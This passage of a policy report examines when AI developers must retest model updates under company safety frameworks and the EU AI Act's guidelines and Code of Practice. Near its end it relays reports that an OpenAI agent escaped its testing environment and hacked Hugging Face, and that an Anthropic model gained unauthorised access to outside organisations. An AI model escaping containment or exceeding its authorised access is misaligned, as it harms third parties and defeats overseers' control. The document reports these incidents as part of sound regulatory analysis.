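- an incremental update or a distilled model with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability.

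The third example matters most for updates that don't change the weights. The fourth is hard to apply in practice because OpenAI has to measure an update's capabilities before it can know that they have risen unexpectedly. The rule therefore depends on some routine testing of every update, but OpenAI decides how much. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

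Two releases from 2025 show how much discretion this leaves developers. In June, OpenAI released o3-pro, which spends more computing on each answer than o3, and referred readers to o3's system card because both use the same underlying model. In August, however, OpenAI ran its biology evaluations separately on the "pro" version of GPT-5, which also uses extra computing. It did so because the extra computing could raise some scores and the standard version was already near the "High" threshold for that domain. A multiple of effective compute does not account for distance from a threshold, which is sensible to consider because a small gain matters more when a model is just below a dangerous level than when it is far away.

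More recently, on 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. It had released the model less than four weeks earlier. Dots are a plausible example of changed deployment conditions, because running continuously gives the same model more time and more opportunities to act.

A week earlier, OpenAI had also revised some of its alignment evaluations and published Astra's results on the new versions. This kind of retesting keeps later comparisons fair. If a successor is tested on the revised version and the baseline only on the old one, a difference in their scores may come from the test itself.

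Astra also shows a limit of any rule that looks for new thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. That puts it at "Critical", the higher of the framework's two levels. A successor twice as good at hacking would have no further cyber threshold to reach. Under version 2, the question for such an update is whether the existing safeguards are still adequate, and OpenAI has to notice that they might not be.

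### Google DeepMind's later versions

Google DeepMind has also dropped its 6x trigger. Its Frontier Safety Framework is now at version 3.1. Version 3.0, from September 2025, required a risk assessment when Google first released a new frontier model to outside users, and another for any later version of that model that had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. This duty ended when Google retired the model or released a more capable one.

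The end point saves work on old models, on the assumption that the assessment of a stronger model also covers the weaker one. This assumption can fail if post-training makes the older model more capable than the newer one in a particular area. Something similar happened when DeepSeek's finished V4-Flash outscored the preview of a much larger model in the same family on a coding test.

The table breaks each retesting rule into its four parts. It lists Anthropic's three triggers separately because they have different baselines and consequences.

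| Developer and version | Baseline | Quantity | Threshold | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4, periodic | None | Time | 3 to 6 months | Risk Report on all public models and some internal ones | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic 3.4, public release | All models with a public risk analysis | Capability | "Significantly more capable" | Published analysis of the new model | Anthropic |
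| Anthropic 3.4, internal use | All models with a public risk analysis | Risk from misalignment or automated research | "Significantly" exceeds the baseline | Published analysis within 30 days | Anthropic |
| OpenAI 2 | Existing Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Capability and conditions of use | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not address | Assessment of capabilities and, if needed, safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
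| Google DeepMind 3.0 | Earlier version of the same model | Capability and performance | Meaningful new capabilities or a material improvement | Further risk assessment | Google |

### How openly developers change their rules

Because the frameworks are voluntary, a developer can also change what it must test by rewriting its framework. *Silent Revision*, a study from September 2026, traces 710 commitments across twelve pairs of earlier and later framework versions. Of the changes it traces, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Under the study's strict standard, 64% of the material changes went unidentified.

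One author coded the commitments with the help of an AI model, and another person might distinguish material changes from rewordings differently. The 64% depends especially on that distinction and on how specific a company's notice must be to count. A 75% share of weakened or removed commitments also does not mean that the frameworks became 75% weaker overall, because a company might drop several minor promises while adding an important one.

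Anthropic's record shows why the standard for notice matters. In October 2024, the company announced in its changelog that it was lengthening the testing interval from three months to six, and gave its reasons. The change to the baseline for new public models probably dates from version 3.3, of May 2026. The changelog entry for that version records only that Anthropic "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models". A lenient coder could count this as notice, but a strict one might not, because the entry does not indicate whether the rule became tighter or looser.

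Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison of version 3.3 of its policy with the previous version, so readers can find the change. Its policy page listed no such comparison for version 3.0, which removed the numerical triggers.

### Which tests Anthropic repeated

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after version 5.1. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company describes them as an upgrade, with improvements in areas such as coding, reasoning and vision. It did not rely on the 5.1 results for biology. It ran new exercises with experts, whose results Mowshowitz quotes at length:

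- No report that the expert teams wrote with the model's help has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.
- Thirteen of the 16 participants in the exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, and 14 of the 16 in the one on rare-earth elements, thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model.
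- The model often overestimated how original its ideas were, and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

The estimated time saved rose by a factor of about 1.8 (15 ÷ 8.4), which looks like a significant gain, but the plans remained mostly unworkable, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know what higher number would have changed that conclusion. This seems a fair request, because without an answer a reader can't tell whether a feasibility score of 4 or 8 out of 10 would have mattered.

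The system card also includes testing by the UK's AI Security Institute and a report by METR on the model's capabilities. For misalignment, Anthropic updated an earlier risk analysis and described what had changed. This is reasonable for a point release, as long as the earlier analysis still applies to whatever the company did not re-examine.

The old numerical rule in version 2.2 might have required less. Ten weeks is well short of its six-month limit, so the policy would have required a full assessment only if Mythos 5.2 had reached the 4x condition or the Responsible Scaling Officer had ordered one. On its own judgement, the company ran two expensive human exercises that the time limit alone would not have required.

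Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 much more lightly than the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. For Mythos Preview, it used automated tests, expert red teaming (specialists probing what the model can do), and two biology trials with human participants. The biology results in the Opus 5 system card come only from automated evaluations, including one on designing RNA sequences and another on predicting which altered virus shells would still package their genetic material.

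According to *Parv Mahajan's Shortform*, Anthropic skipped the human trials because it did not have time. Mahajan adds that Opus 5 scored about as well as or better than Mythos 5 on nearly every automated benchmark. He accepts Anthropic's conclusions about the risk but calls the reasoning behind them deeply flawed.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of a later model's chemical and biological results, makes the weakness in that reasoning clearer. Anthropic based its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 mostly on tests with people, in which the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. MCNAIR also found that the newest automated test for novel weapons dated from 28 May 2026. If it takes tests with people to reveal a model's remaining weaknesses, equal scores on automated tests are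 poor evidence that two models have the same weaknesses.

Anthropic could reply that Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than the already assessed Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. If the stronger model falls short of a threshold, the weaker one should too. This argument works if a model that is weaker overall is also weaker in biology. It is less convincing for a model that matches or beats its baseline on biology tests but trails it elsewhere.

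Restoring a numerical trigger would probably not have solved this problem. Under version 2.2, a model with similar automated scores would not have counted as notably more capable, and the fourfold condition would not have required a human trial. Opus 5 needed a rule about which tests are informative enough to support a comparison.

### When the company crosses a threshold before the model

Another case from November 2026 shows that a company can change its view of a threshold without testing a new model. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic reaches the threshold for automated AI research if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include automation.

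Anthropic uses effective compute to illustrate a doubling in the rate of progress. If a normal year brings a threefold rise in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms, effective compute grows ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). The policy still uses effective compute to illustrate a danger threshold, but Anthropic no longer uses it to decide when to test.

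In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met this threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true because the system card is about one model, while the filing rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

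Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 should have met the threshold too. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If all progress sped up by a factor of 1.9, effective compute would rise about 65-fold in a year (9^1.9), compared with 81-fold in Anthropic's example. With a factor of 3, it would rise 729-fold (9^3).

Version 3.4 specifies, however, that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. An estimate of how much AI contributes is therefore not enough by itself to determine whether the threshold is met.

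The distinction between company and model affects when Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report. Review is required if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. If the company meets the threshold because of models it expects to build, it is unclear whether any existing model fits the definition.

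### Numbers and judgement

One argument for relying on judgement instead of a fixed rule is that a rule can require unnecessary testing. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation in its assessment of AI research, though Sonnet 5 was the most capable model in the cheaper Sonnet line. A rule that compared each Sonnet with the previous one might have required a full assessment of Sonnet 5, taking up experts' time that would be better spent on Mythos, a stronger model already on the market.

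Precise methods also go out of date. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy set a sixfold safety buffer and specified how much compute to use to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic dropped both requirements in October 2024 because it had found that new research could make a specified method obsolete and that its tests could not reliably predict how large the buffer needed to be. It admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It used observations and rough predictions instead, which it considered safe while capabilities rose smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

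More recently, the tests have become less useful for setting numerical thresholds. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September system card, describes a shift from formal tests to "largely vibe checks" for the higher biology and autonomy thresholds. The models keep reaching the top of the formal tests. Suppose two models score 95% on an exam, but one would succeed at a real laboratory project 10% of the time and the other 40%. A rule based on exam scores would treat them the same, and someone would have to judge the difference from messier evidence.

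The main drawback of relying on judgement is that it is harder to check. Outsiders could not verify Anthropic's 4x trigger either, since they lacked its efficiency figures, but an auditor inside the company could have, at least in principle, by comparing the training records with the rule. Anthropic commissions a review roughly once a year of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. Under a 4x rule, that reviewer could find that a model had reached 4.3x without a full assessment. Under version 3.4, the reviewer can confirm that somebody considered whether the model was significantly more capable, but has no standard in the policy for showing that their answer was wrong. An employee who wanted to report a violation would have the same problem.

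This is worse because the company judges significance while preparing a release, when finding the model significantly more capable would bring extra work and perhaps delay. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's judgements are right most of the time, but an outsider would struggle to recognise a wrong one.

A framework can set a numerical minimum for when to retest and leave the rest to judgement. Version 2.2 did this by letting the Responsible Scaling Officer order a full assessment of a model that met neither condition. Version 3.4 keeps that discretion, but the only numerical testing requirement left is the schedule of Risk Reports, which outsiders can easily check. Anthropic's first report came out in February 2026, and the August report makes the next one due by February 2027.

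## How EU law treats a provider's own updates

In the European Union, a regulator can check whether a company was right to release an update without new tests. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

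The Act does not specify when an update turns one model into another. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the law, states that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but gives no threshold. The Commission gave its own answer in guidelines it published on 18 July 2025 and formally adopted that November.

### One pre-training run, one model

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". Whatever the provider does to the model after that, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models". The rule also covers work that somebody else does on the provider's behalf. (It is paragraph 22 of the adopted text and paragraph 23 of the July version.)

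The Commission chose this broad reading because providers develop models through overlapping techniques, such as distilling one model into another, merging the weights of several models, or storing the weights with fewer digits to cut running costs. It is hard to tell which of these steps creates a new model, whereas a large pre-training run is expensive, rare and fairly easy to identify.

Under the guidelines, DeepSeek's V4-Flash-0731 and its April preview, for example, are one model, although their weights differ. The amount of post-training makes no difference. If a provider uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and later adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, it is still the same model, even though two-thirds of its training compute comes from the update.

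Distillation is harder to classify. Suppose a provider trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses it to generate training text with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and trains a small model on that text with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines count the compute used to generate the text, unless the text is public, but not the compute used to train the large model. The small model's total is therefore 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold. If the small model is a later stage of the large one's lifecycle, the systemic-risk duties cover it. If its training counts as a separate large pre-training run, the presumption of systemic risk doesn't apply. The guidelines mention distillation as a reason for reading "model" broadly, which supports treating the small model as part of the large one's lifecycle. But they also define a large pre-training run as one that builds general capabilities from a large amount of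 data, and training a small model from scratch might fit that definition.

### The threshold in the April 2025 draft

Three months earlier, the Commission had been considering a numerical test. In the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a provider's change to its own model could create a "distinct model" in two ways:

- For the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training data, the line was roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That was a third of the compute at which the draft presumed a model to be general-purpose.
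- For the systemic-risk duties, the change had to alter the systemic risk significantly. The AI Office would presume this above roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25.

Any other change by the same provider would have produced only a new "model version". Only the second line matters for dangerous capability evaluations, because those are part of the systemic-risk duties.

| Compute used for the provider's own update | April draft, general duties | April draft, systemic-risk duties | Final guidelines |
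|---|---|---|---|
| None (new tools, for example) | Version | Version | Same model |
| 10^22 FLOP | Distinct model | Version | Same model |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Distinct model | Presumed distinct model | Same model |
| A new large pre-training run | Distinct model | Distinct model | New model |

Both thresholds were fixed amounts, so updates would have crossed them more easily as models grew. An update of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is a third of the compute used to train a 10^25 FLOP model but only 3.3% of that used to train a 10^26 FLOP model. Reinforcement learning now takes up a large enough share of training that many ordinary point releases of the biggest models might have counted as distinct models. That may be one reason the Commission dropped the test. The draft had stated that this part was especially likely to change.

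The law firm Clifford Chance notes in *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* that the one-third threshold no longer appears to apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), another law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, states more firmly that the provider's later development is "never a new model". A compute test still applies only to other companies that modify the model.

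Dropping the draft threshold matters less than it appears to, because the threshold would have missed fine-tuning that uses little compute and every update that uses no training. Under the draft, a version could also need a new risk assessment in other cases, which the AI Office left the Code of Practice to specify. The final guidelines treat all of a provider's own updates this way. But dropping the threshold did remove a minimum requirement. Under the draft, a provider could not have argued that an update above 3 × 10^24 FLOP was too minor for a separate assessment.

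### What changes when an update is the same model

A provider must keep assessing a model after updating it, even if it has already assessed that model. The guidelines (paragraph 23 of the adopted text) require systemic-risk assessment and mitigation "continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle". The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions". Releasing a much stronger version seems to be a key decision, though the guidelines do not list such decisions. Providers must also keep the model's technical documentation up to date.

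So the lifecycle rule has little effect on whether a provider must assess an update. It has more effect on three procedural matters.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Since an update doesn't create a new model, a provider that has already notified the Commission presumably need not do so again. A provider whose model is below the threshold must keep counting its training compute for as long as the model exists. For example, a model that used 7 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training and 2 × 10^24 in post-training has a total of 9 × 10^24. If the provider plans an update of 1.5 × 10^24 a year later, the total will rise to 1.05 × 10^25. The two weeks start when the provider knows this, which may be before it starts training the update. Because the count is cumulative, splitting a large update into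 small ones doesn't avoid the threshold.

The Commission accepts compute estimates within 30%, so a reported 9 × 10^24 could really be as much as 11.7 × 10^24, which is over the threshold. If a provider generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The same seems to apply to reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at each task. The provider need not count the compute for testing the model, or for training a separate model that scores its answers.

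The second concerns models with an exemption. A provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite being trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, for instance because it is far behind the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the systemic-risk duties no longer apply. The provider must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind that decision changes substantially. Post-training that brought the model level with the most advanced ones would surely count as such a change.

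The third is the transition period. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line. Clifford Chance argues that a provider could keep updating such a model and still rely on the later date, because it remains the same model. A new large pre-training run would end the extension. The guidelines support this argument quite directly. The Commission wrote of the 2027 date that "[t]his covers such models throughout their entire lifecycle."

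The result can look arbitrary. Suppose one company released a model in July 2025 and another released an equally capable one in September. Both add the same reinforcement learning in January 2027, and their models gain the same dangerous abilities. The second company must assess its update by the time of release, while the first can argue that it has until August. Clifford Chance itself recommends weighing all the available guidance where the position is unclear, and a court might well be reluctant to grant the extension to a model that had changed almost beyond recognition. The problem also shrinks with time, since any company that pre-trains a successor loses the extension for that successor.

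### Lighter tests at trigger points

The guidelines establish that a provider must keep assessing its model, but they don't specify which tests to run after which update. That detail is in the Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote for models with systemic risk. Providers who sign the Code (signatories) follow the chapter to show that they comply with Article 55. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

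Under Measure 1.1, each signatory writes a safety framework, much like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The framework must describe and justify the trigger points at which the company will run extra, lighter evaluations. Measure 1.2 suggests basing these points on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute (the computing a model uses when it answers) and affordances (what the model's surroundings let it do, such as use tools). A company could use Anthropic's old threshold of a fourfold rise in effective compute as one trigger point and the addition of any new tool as another.

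These evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full standard for rigour. If concerns arise from their results, from monitoring after release or from a serious incident, the signatory must widen or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one.

In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The evaluations used to analyse the risks must use the best available methods for drawing out what the model can do, and independent outside evaluators must usually take part. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. That is four weeks, compared with the ten weeks between Anthropic's versions 5.1 and 5.2. Signatories need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

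The weak part of this arrangement is that companies choose their own trigger points. If a company chose only training compute, adding a new tool would never trigger a lighter test. But the company would have to justify that choice in writing, and the AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. Companies' older triggers had no comparable outside reader.

### When a full assessment is due

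Signatories must carry out a full assessment before they first place a model on the EU market. The company then submits a Model Report to the AI Office. Since an update belongs to a model that is already on the market, this first requirement would not apply to it, and Measure 7.6 fills the gap. A signatory must update its Model Report, and repeat the full assessment behind it, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for why the risks are acceptable "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

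- A condition has come true that the company itself had listed as one that would defeat its case.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute".
- The ways in which people use the model, or the systems that contain it, have changed materially or will do so.
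- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the earlier assessment, for instance because evaluation methods have improved.

The Code's baseline differs from that of the company triggers. Anthropic compares a new model with earlier models, whereas under the Code the provider compares the updated model with the argument in the last Model Report.

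Suppose a report puts the dangerous level at 60 points on a hacking scale, gives the model's score as 40, and relies on a safety margin of at least 15 points. If an update scores 43, the margin is 17 and the safety case holds. If it scores 48, the margin is 12 and the safety case fails, although the score rose by only eight points. A model that rose from 10 to 43 would also have a margin of 17, but its abilities would have changed materially. The better reading is that the drafters treated such a change as reason enough to look again, since they listed it as a separate ground, though the provider could argue that nothing has undermined its safety case.

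The first ground partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that readers can't tell what result would change a company's conclusion. Measure 7.2 requires a signatory to state in its Model Report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case would no longer hold. A signatory can still write vague conditions, and the public may never see them, because the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office does see them and can compare them with later results.

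The fifth ground can require a new assessment even if the model has not changed. If researchers find a better way to draw out a model's abilities, an old result may understate the risk. OpenAI did similar work when it retested GPT-6 Astra on revised alignment evaluations.

The table applies the rules to the kinds of update that developers make.

| Change | New model under the guidelines? | What can require a full assessment |
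|---|---|---|
| New pre-training run | Yes | First release on the EU market |
| More reinforcement learning or fine-tuning | No | Further post-training, if the change is material |
| Distillation | Probably not, but unsettled | Material change in capabilities, or first release if it is a new model |
| New tools | No | Access to additional tools, if the change is material |
| More computing at the time of use | No | Increase in inference compute, if the change is material |
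| Weaker safeguards | No | Loss of a safeguard on which the company's case relied |
| Wider access | No | Material change in use |

The Code therefore reaches updates that a compute trigger would miss entirely. Its weakness is the word "materially", which the provider interprets first.

### Deadlines for the new assessment

Under the Code, a signatory that deliberately changes a model and makes the changed version available on the market must finish both the full assessment and the updated report before release. This is stricter than Anthropic's own 30-day limit for internal models. When the reassessment has another cause, such as an incident, the signatory must finish "within a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. This more flexible deadline also seems to apply to a changed model that only the signatory's own staff use, which would still leave internal use with a looser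 deadline than public release.

The AI Office doesn't approve updates in advance. It can object once it learns what the company concluded, which may be after the update is released. A signatory has five business days from approving an updated Model Report to provide it, and can take up to 15 more if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. If it takes the extra time, it must immediately send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

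A time limit covers changes that each seem too small to matter. For models that are among a signatory's most capable on the market, the company must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on a full assessment. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
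- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed, for every systemic risk.

Measure 7.6 requires an immediate update for material changes, but the first exception to the six-monthly report applies only if the model has not changed. Read literally, this means a series of minor improvements is enough to make the report due, even if none of them is material or crosses a threshold on its own.

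The second exception avoids duplicate work, because the new model will come with its own report. If a report is due on 1 July and a stronger model is scheduled for release on 20 July, the company can skip updating the old model's report. The Code does not specify what happens if the launch is delayed until October. The sensible reading is that the old model's report becomes due again once the new launch date is at least a month away, but a company could miss several launch dates it had called imminent before anyone objected.

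After the new model comes out, the six-monthly duty for the old one ends if it is no longer among the company's most capable models. The company must still respond to material changes. Google DeepMind's framework drops its duty to reassess a model when a more capable one comes out, so the Code is stricter on this point.

Anthropic's old six-month limit left room for large capability gains between tests. The same interval matters less under the Code, because a company must assess any material change before releasing it. The six-monthly report is a backstop for changes the company misjudged and for smaller ones that added up.

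The AI Office also gets some advance notice of updates, because each Model Report must describe, at a high level, the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. An official who read in January that a company planned extensive reinforcement learning on hacking tasks could ask in April why no updated report had arrived.

### Many versions of one model

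One model can have so many assessments because, under the Code's glossary, a "model" can have many versions. These include versions fine-tuned for different purposes, versions with "access to different tools", and versions with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 would be two versions of one model.

The word "model" then refers to whichever versions are relevant in context. In a risk assessment, it generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the widely used, and those with few or no safeguards. When the Code compares one model with another, the word means a single version. Otherwise a company could pick its weakest version for the comparison and apply the result to all of them.

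The Code counts a change of tools as a new version of a model, whereas Sun and colleagues proposed treating tools as part of the system around the model. The drafters had little choice, because their chapter applies only to providers of models, but they recognised that a model's risk depends on the software around it and the computing available when it runs. If the definition had excluded tools, a company could have greatly extended what a model could do in practice without changing the "model" that the rules cover.

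### One update through the whole procedure

Suppose a signatory releases a model in the EU on 4 January 2027. The model can write code but cannot run it. In its Model Report, the company argues that the cyber risk is acceptable because the model solves 12 of 40 hacking challenges, and says this argument would no longer hold at 18. On 1 March, the company wants to give the model a command line and internet access without changing its weights.

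Under the guidelines, the updated model is still the same model. The update adds no training compute, so the company does not have to notify the Commission again. The April draft would have led to the same answer. The glossary treats the model with its new tools as a new version.

If the company's framework lists affordances among its trigger points, the company must run a lighter evaluation, such as the same 40 challenges with the tools switched on. The model now solves 21, which is past 18 and so meets one of the company's own conditions for a full assessment. Extra tools are in any case a named example of a material change. The company must carry out the full assessment before 1 March.

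The company can keep results that the tools don't affect, perhaps including tests of how persuasive the model's writing is. It will need to repeat the cyber evaluations, and probably those on loss of control, because a model that can run programs on an outside network has more ways to act without supervision. It should also check whether internet access changes the results for biology. If the evaluations take 20 business days, they must begin by 1 February.

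If the company finds the cyber risk unacceptable, it can add safeguards, such as giving the tools only to vetted users, and then assess the risk again. If it finds the risk acceptable, it updates the Model Report with a changelog and releases the tools. If it approves the report on Friday 26 February, the AI Office must receive it by 5 March, or about three weeks later with the extra time allowed for companies acting in good faith.

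The Code requires full assessments to reflect how a company expects people to use a model, including the tools that it plans or is considering. If the company was already planning the command line in December, it should have tested the model with one before the January release. It could then rely on those results in March if the tools were the same, which could make the procedure much shorter.

Suppose instead that the company's trigger points cover only compute and time, and its managers believe the new tools make no material difference. They release the tools on 1 March without testing. The next fixed date is 4 July, when the six-monthly report is due. For four months, people can use a model that solves 21 challenges, while its safety case was written for one that solves 12. The company would be breaching Measure 7.6 if it had reasonable grounds to believe the tools made a material difference,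 but without a test it has fewer such grounds. It therefore matters a great deal whether the AI Office insists on affordances as a trigger point.

### Legal force and enforcement

Unlike Article 55, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines set out how the Commission reads the Act when enforcing it, so a provider that ignores them is relying on the court to disagree with the Commission. The Commission can also amend or withdraw the guidelines, and a future version could bring back a compute threshold for a provider's own updates without any change to the Act.

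The Code is voluntary. A company that signs it can expect the Commission to focus on whether it follows the Code, and the Commission may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. According to the guidelines, it may also receive more requests for information than a signatory, including about modifications made throughout the model's lifecycle.

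For the first year, enforcement was deliberately lenient. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million.

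The first known enforcement steps concern incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents volunteered by the companies to be insufficient. Its questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that both companies were likely to face EU investigations.

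None of these reports accuses a company of releasing an update without the required tests. They are still relevant to updates because, under Measure 7.6, a serious incident or near miss, including one involving a similar model, is itself grounds for a new assessment. A signatory that has had such an incident should be able to show the AI Office either an updated report or a reason its earlier case still holds.

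Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all, and that some point to an exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A model from a new pre-training run that is still being tested fits that wording.

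On the Commission's reading, an unreleased update to an existing model is the same model as the one already on sale, so the provider would struggle to argue that it has not yet been placed on the market. The lifecycle rule may help providers of older models by giving them extra time until August 2027, but it also brings pre-release testing of an update within the Act, whereas pre-release testing of a wholly new model might fall outside it.

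## Modifying another company's model or system under the EU AI Act

The lifecycle rule covers only a provider's changes to its own model, but other companies also change models and the products built on them. A start-up might continue training a model it downloaded, or a retailer might reconfigure recruitment software it bought. The AI Act has two tests for whether such a company becomes a provider, with a provider's duties. The substantial modification test applies to high-risk AI systems, and a test based on training compute applies to general-purpose models. Only the compute test can lead to a duty to run dangerous capability evaluations.

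### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or grading students. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this check itself.

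Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that meets both of these conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Under Article 43(4), a system changed in this way needs a new conformity assessment. If a different company made the change, Article 25 makes that company the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties.

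*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, gives an example from recruitment. A retailer buys a tool whose vendor has assessed it for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

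Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or adjust the scoring weights in the vendor's settings menu. The vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, which could change the tool's accuracy considerably. Companies that had no part in developing a general-purpose model can therefore face the question of whether an update to it substantially modifies a system built on it.

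### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Suppose a provider documents that its recruitment tool will keep learning from new applications, and shows that the tool remains acceptable at any accuracy from 88% to 94%. A fall from 91% to 89% is within the documented range, but if accuracy falls to 85%, the provider may need a new assessment even though the learning procedure is the same.

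A provider's first assessment therefore determines how much it can change later without a new one. A broad plan avoids repeat assessments, but the provider has to justify the full range of planned changes at the start. The plan also covers only the provider's own system. CERRE describes a hospital where one vendor's software scores patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's software uses that score to set how sensitive its alarms are after the operation. If the first vendor recalibrates its scores within its plan, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm software or made a substantial modification to either system.

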